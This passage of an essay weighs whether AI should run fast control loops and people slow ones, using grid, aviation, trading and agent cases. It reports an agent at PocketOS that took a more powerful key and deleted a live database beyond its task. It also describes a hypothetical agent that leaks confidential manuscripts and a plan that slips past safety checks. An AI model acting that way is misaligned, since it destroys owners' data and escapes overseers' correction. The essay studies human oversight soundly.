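| Iberian grid, 2025 | Overvoltage protection at power plants | Plant owners, within Spanish rules | Too few generators controlling voltage | No |
| Air Inter 148 | Autopilot | The pilots, about a minute before | Limits on speed, but none on height above the ground | Yes, but the crew didn't notice |
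| Air France 447 | Flight-control computers | The pilot flying | Stall protection, until the airspeed readings failed | Yes, but the crew misread the situation |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS | Boeing's engineers | A limit on each command, not on the total | One crew in three did |
| Flash Crash | Trading programs | A fund company and trading firms | A five-second pause in futures | Only automatically |
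| Knight Capital | Order router | Customers, whose orders retired code mishandled | Nothing that could block an order | Yes, but staff took 45 minutes |
| Virginia data centres | Switches to backup power | Data-centre owners | Nothing on the combined loss | No |
| PocketOS | A coding agent's tool calls | The user, then the agent itself | A backup the customer couldn't count on | No |
| California outage reviews | Agents that check requests | Grid staff | Staff make the final decision | Yes |

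Most of these cases are accidents, so the table can show how an arrangement fails but can't be used to estimate how often. Similar loops work correctly every day, as the relays on two other British power lines did on the afternoon of the 2019 disturbance.

The argument for dividing authority by speed has five premises:

1. Some actions are due before a person can act.
2. A fast loop only pursues targets that someone gives it.
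3. It can do only bounded harm before the slow loop acts again.
4. The choices that matter belong to the slow loops.
5. People there can understand and correct what the fast loops do.

The conclusion is that AI should control the fast loops and people the slow ones. If every premise were true, people would make all the important choices and could repair the effects of the others.

### Actions that can't wait

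The premise about deadlines is the easiest to defend, because some errors grow too fast for anyone to correct by hand. Giving a person a nominal role doesn't help. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow the example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. That person is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control the outcome.

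Many deadlines, though, result from design choices. Engineers chose to make the X-29 unstable, exchanges chose continuous trading, and Railway needed only a software change to give its customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion. Slower designs have drawbacks, such as a less agile aircraft or a missed trade, so somebody has to decide whether the extra speed is worth losing the chance to intervene. Only some deadlines leave no such choice. For example, a short circuit on a major power line has to be cleared in under a tenth of a second.

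A short deadline doesn't require AI in particular, either. Droop control needs only one line of arithmetic, and even A-CPES leaves the fastest grid controls to conventional equipment. The case for using AI in fast work is stronger when nobody can write down the rule, as with the movements of a robot's fingers. On power grids, AI is mostly being introduced in slower work, in outage reviews and planning, which is the reverse of the proposed division.

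### Does an agent pursue only the targets it receives?

A turbine's governor, the device that carries out droop control, fully fits the premise about targets. Its target is a frequency, and anyone with a meter can check whether it is responding correctly. An AI agent is given a sentence instead, and has to work out what the person meant, choose intermediate goals and decide when the job is finished. At PocketOS, the user assigned a routine task and the agent added the goal of deleting a volume. The premise, taken literally, is therefore false for AI agents, because they do part of the outer loop's work inside the fast loop.

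The best reply is that literal obedience can be just as dangerous. Air Inter's autopilot held its target descent rate almost perfectly until the aircraft hit a mountain. A controller that could infer the crew wanted to reach the runway might have flagged that rate.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, make a similar point about a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver was using the car's Autopilot, and neither he nor the car braked for a lorry crossing the road. The car would have responded if he had touched the brake, but its designers had not equipped it to act on his general wish to arrive safely. A car equipped to do that could, for example, have slowed down and stopped at the roadside after he ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

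This reply replaces the original premise with the claim that the fast loop responds to what people want. That claim is harder to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a system tracks a reason only if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent could likewise please its user for months by responding to something that merely accompanies what the user wants.

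*CARE-Drive* (2026) applies this kind of test to driving decisions made by vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. It examines whether the decisions change systematically in response to explicit human reasons. This is the right sort of evidence, but it is weaker than the evidence for a governor. A governor follows a simple rule, so an engineer can test it at a few frequencies and calculate its response at the rest. A small change in wording or circumstances can alter how a model interprets its goal, and a model that responds to stated reasons may still miss unstated ones.

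An AI that interprets its goal can therefore serve the purpose behind the premise, sometimes better than a governor could. But its supervisors have to accept statistical evidence that it does, and they have a greater need for limits that hold even when it misinterprets the goal.

### Harm before the next correction

A fast loop's design determines whether its harm is bounded. The British grid withstood the loss of a 1,000 MW cable in July 2019 because people had arranged enough reserve to cover it. The systems at Boeing and Knight Capital limited each step but not the total, and at PocketOS a single step was enough to cause the harm.

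A defender can turn the premise into a condition, so that a loop may run alone only if its possible harm is small and recoverable within the intervention time. This is sound engineering, but authority would then depend on the bound on harm from the section on agents, and speed is only one of the quantities in that bound. Some slow processes, such as negotiating a binding contract, would also fail the condition.

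People who want to apply this condition to AI agents have little public evidence to guide them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance frameworks, and counted how many clearly showed each kind of control.

| What the source clearly shows | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent reaches its tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
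| Where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

As Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge, the controls missing from these counts may still exist. They chose sources for their technical detail, not as a representative sample, and 46 of the 63 were research papers, which often have little reason to discuss recovery or complaints. Still, someone relying on these documents could learn how an agent's actions are recorded far more easily than how to reverse them, even though recording an action doesn't by itself limit the harm it causes.

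### When small decisions become policy

Much of the evidence supports the premise that the important choices belong to the slow loops. People decided how much reserve Britain would hold, and Spanish rules kept solar plants from helping control voltage. But many small, fast decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice.

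Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the agent declines half of all short-notice requests and a tenth of the others, without considering who sent them. If 80% of students' requests come at short notice, but only 20% of everyone else's do, the shares it declines are

students: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

others: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

When each group makes 50 requests, the agent turns away 21 students and 9 other people. No single refusal looks wrong, but students now have less access to their supervisor.

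The strongest reply is that people can govern such decisions by setting limits and checking samples, as they already do in large organisations. A tax authority audits a selection of returns, and its head doesn't need to read the rest. The group leader could set a maximum refusal rate for students, or compare a random sample of students' requests with a sample of other people's. She would need a manageable number, about 30 from each group, to clearly distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

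Sampling works less well for rare actions. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards unpublished manuscripts about half a dozen times. Each recipient has a plausible reason to see the work, but together the messages circulate it more widely than the group's confidentiality rules allow. Suppose the agent does this six times in a month and the leader reads a random tenth of its messages. The chance that she sees at least one of the six is

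1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

and the chance that she sees two or more, enough to suspect a pattern, is only 11%. By then she can't recall the manuscripts. A limit on the total is better here, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it forwards a second one. Samples suit patterns that a person can correct later, and they can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. A limit can prevent permanent harm, but only if someone has anticipated it.

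Both methods require someone responsible for the combined effect of many separate decisions. In Virginia, each data-centre owner could have inspected its own switches without finding the danger to the grid. Only an organisation with authority over all the owners could limit their combined effect. Baum and colleagues consider only a single person supervising one or more agents, and say that shared responsibility needs further work.

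Choices are also hard to sort by speed, because the same value can matter at every level. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a self-driving car might save time by choosing a faster route, overtaking, or avoiding hesitation that disrupts traffic. A carmaker that shortens the pause at junctions by half a second makes one slow decision that affects millions of fast ones. If further training leads a learned driving model to pause for less time, the same change in policy may happen without anyone deciding on it.

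### Time to think and knowing what to correct

Having hours to think helps people only if they know what the fast loops are doing. Spanish operators had no live view of the shortfall in reactive power, few 737 MAX pilots had heard of MCAS, and Knight's staff could see an account growing but couldn't tell why. AI can make this knowledge harder to get. The numbers that pass between Helix's upper layers have no units, and an agent that relaxes a safety limit can produce a plan that passes every later check.

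Layered control lets supervisors work without understanding everything, which is arguably its main advantage, but only within the conditions the designers assumed. Supervisors therefore need a warning when those conditions fail. On Air France 447, the flight computers signalled their switch to simpler rules, but the crew still didn't recognise the stall.

AI might also help people supervise other AI systems by explaining their decisions or condensing thousands of actions into a page. Shi and DiFranzo see two risks in this. A short summary can leave out the step that mattered, and the system that acted may also write the explanation and judge the result. A separate checker reduces the second risk if it has its own evidence, but it can repeat the first system's mistake if it reads only that system's report.

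Even if all these difficulties were solved and the five premises were true, the argument would show only that people could safely confine themselves to the slow loops. Whether people should control those loops would remain open, since an AI might plan tomorrow's electricity supply better than any dispatcher. The case for giving people the slow loops has to rest on something besides speed, such as the seriousness of the decisions or the need for someone to answer for them.

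### Assigning authority by stakes and reversibility

One alternative is to give people the decisions that could do serious or permanent harm and let AI make the rest, however fast or slow they are. Shi and DiFranzo apply this idea to agents and would place human checks before changes that are consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects someone other than the user. They don't recommend more approvals in general, because people who see too many start to consent out of habit.

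| Decision | Time available | If it goes wrong | By speed | By stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a robot's lean | Thousandths of a second | The next correction can repair it | AI | AI |
| Screen a routine outage request | Hours | Staff can usually change the schedule | Person | AI, with samples |
| Delete a live database | As long as the owner likes | Permanent without a backup | AI, if it counts as one fast tool call | Person |
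| Avoid a mid-air collision | Seconds | Hundreds of deaths | AI | Person |
| Set the size of a grid's reserve | Months | Widespread power cuts | Person | Person |

The stakes principle works better than speed for the database and the outage request. It frees people from a slow but routine job and doesn't let an agent destroy a company's records merely because it can act quickly. Collision avoidance is the hard case because the stakes are high enough that a person should decide, but the deadline leaves no time for long deliberation.

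Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same height, each at 240 metres per second. They are 12 kilometres apart when their collision-avoidance systems act, so they have

12,000 / (240 + 240) = 25 seconds

The two systems coordinate, so one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If each begins to move after five seconds and changes height at 25 feet per second, they pass with a vertical separation of

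2 × 25 × (25 − 5) = 1,000 feet

If both crews spend another ten seconds deciding whether to approve the manoeuvre, the separation falls to 500 feet. If the crews ignore the systems and each chooses at random whether to climb or descend, half the time they choose the same direction and gain no separation.

A rough rule, devised for this comparison, shows what approval is worth. Let p be the chance that the machine's choice is wrong, q the chance that a person catches the error, H the harm it would cause, and C the average cost of making the machine wait. Approval is worthwhile if

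qpH > C

Suppose that one database deletion in 1,000 is wrong, that each wrong deletion costs £500,000, and that a careful reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones. Having the reviewer approve every deletion then saves an average of 0.9 × 0.001 × £500,000 = £450 per deletion, and costs perhaps £5 of the reviewer's time.

In the air, waiting too long causes the same harm as choosing wrongly. If the delay adds δ to the chance of a collision, C is δH and the condition becomes

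qp > δ

The harm H cancels out, so however many people are on board, approval helps only if the errors a crew would catch outnumber the collisions the delay would cause. With the same values of p and q, the delay would have to cause fewer than nine collisions in 10,000 such encounters, which would be hard to guarantee after halving the separation. High stakes are therefore a reason to get a decision right, but they don't by themselves favour a person over a machine. Speed matters because it determines how much harm waiting would do.

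The actual rules give people a different kind of authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that pilots defer to the collision-avoidance system by default in split-second emergencies but can override it. Policies written beforehand specify when they should do so, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding the system too. People have made the serious decision in advance, as they do when they choose which districts a grid will disconnect first.

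The stakes principle also has a weakness, because somebody has to estimate the stakes correctly. Boeing justified relying on one sensor with a hazard rating that was too low. The stakes can also change during a task, as they did at PocketOS when the agent found a more powerful key. Classifying the stakes once isn't enough if the system can gain new abilities or its backups can go out of date.

### Meaningful human control

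A different principle comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven noticed that nobody had defined the phrase precisely, and proposed two necessary conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates it and who understands both its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects.

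Speed is not part of either condition. A collision-avoidance system can satisfy both even when no person chooses the manoeuvre, because the pilot's responsibility comes from an earlier duty to check that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots can't inspect everything, so they depend on engineers and mechanics, who may be responsible instead if the checks were inadequate.

Applying the tracing condition reveals a fault in the 737 MAX that comparing response times alone would not. Boeing understood MCAS, but most of the pilots responsible for the flights didn't know it existed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn of the same separation of knowledge from responsibility in partly automated cars, when a manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses its terms and conditions to make the driver responsible for them.

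Their paper also examines an older model that closely resembles the proposal to divide authority by speed. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives typical times for each level.

| Level | Time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Minutes to hours | Choosing a route |
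| Tactical | Seconds | Changing lanes, turning, stopping |
| Operational | Hundreds of milliseconds | Steering, pressing the pedals |

A self-driving car could take over the operational and tactical levels and leave the strategic level to its owner. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that counting this as human control would set too low a standard. Someone who chose only the destination would count as being in control, even if they did not know how the car turned that choice into actions and could not influence whether it drove safely.

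They propose ranking reasons by how near they are to the system's behaviour. An intention to brake is a near reason, a plan to get home safely is more distant, and traffic laws and social values are more distant still. The ranking is relative, so an operator's intention to steer a Mars rover around a crater is still a near reason because it concerns one particular movement, even though the rover might not respond for about 14 minutes. Distant reasons also tend to be more complex, and they can belong to legislators or designers as well as to the driver.

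As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a machine two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

In one of the paper's examples, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog and doesn't see a wrecked car ahead. Her car overrides her steering and swerves around the wreck because she wants to get home safely. In another, John sees an accident and tries to drive on, but his car pulls over because the law requires him to help. The examples support one of the paper's most useful conclusions, that more automation can give people more control if it makes the machine respond better to their reasons.

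John's case is less comfortable because the car enforces society's wishes against his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't recommending this policy and that other schemes could give more weight to individual freedom.

A larger problem is that a more distant reason isn't always a better one. At Little Barford in 2019, staff shut down a gas turbine because the steam pressure was unsafe, although the grid badly needed its power. Under the two rules, the general aim of keeping the grid supplied would override this nearer reason. One could rank a still more distant reason, such as protecting workers' lives, above the supply of electricity. But that ranking would depend on a judgement about which reason matters more, which can't be derived from each reason's distance from the action.

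Veluwenkamp raises a related objection in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The system must track reasons that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. Otherwise, a machine that faithfully carried out a careless owner's wishes would pass the test. This requirement makes the principle more demanding, and harder to apply because reasonable people disagree about which reasons count.

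Researchers have started to measure parts of human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with records of behaviour to study drivers of partly automated cars. It covers only the driver, however, and leaves out the other people whose reasons the car should track. A driver may feel in control of a car that responds mainly to its designers' reasons.

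### Rules before action, review afterwards

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight as a way to make meaningful human control practical for agents that take too many steps for anyone to approve. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes down what it is for, what it may do, which values it should weigh and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards that person reads what the agent did and revises the instructions. Software permissions, sandboxes and alarms have to enforce the instructions, since a document alone wouldn't restrain the agent. The approach builds on Sheridan's account of the supervisor's job.

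This closely resembles the original proposal because people again do most of their work slowly, but Baum and colleagues have them work at several speeds. An agent might pause a doubtful action during a task, its user might read the day's results in the evening, and a wider group might look for patterns every few months. People use the less frequent reviews to set rules for the more frequent ones, and they base those rules on evidence from the more frequent reviews. The emergency stop also remains, and someone decides in advance when to use it.

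A person should hold the supervisor's role because a supervisor has duties to particular people, such as students and colleagues, and keeps those duties when an agent does the work. If the agent harms someone whom the supervisor had a duty to protect, the supervisor owes that person an explanation, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm and the supervisor is blameless. The agent's provider may owe one too, if the software failed to follow reasonable instructions. This is a better reason for human authority than slowness, because it would still apply if an AI could plan faster and more accurately than the supervisor.

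Baum and colleagues' account is philosophical, and they have not tested it on a working agent. A rough calculation shows how much it could demand of a supervisor. An agent that handles 40 messages an hour, day and night, handles 6,720 a week. If one in 200 breaks a rule that the supervisor has not yet thought to write down, about 34 will do so before the first weekly review. Reading 5% of the messages at 20 seconds each would take almost two hours, and on average that sample would contain fewer than two of the 34. Baum and colleagues accept that a person without support would fail at this. They want tools that reveal patterns across many actions, and they argue that people should postpone using any high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements.

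Such oversight can also become a ritual, in which somebody signs the rules and files the reviews but the agent's behaviour never changes. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework can make this easier to detect but can't prevent it. An organisation could check by changing a rule in a test environment to see whether the agent acts differently, and by planting known violations in the logs to see how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 4 out of 20, that is evidence that the reviews are missing most violations.
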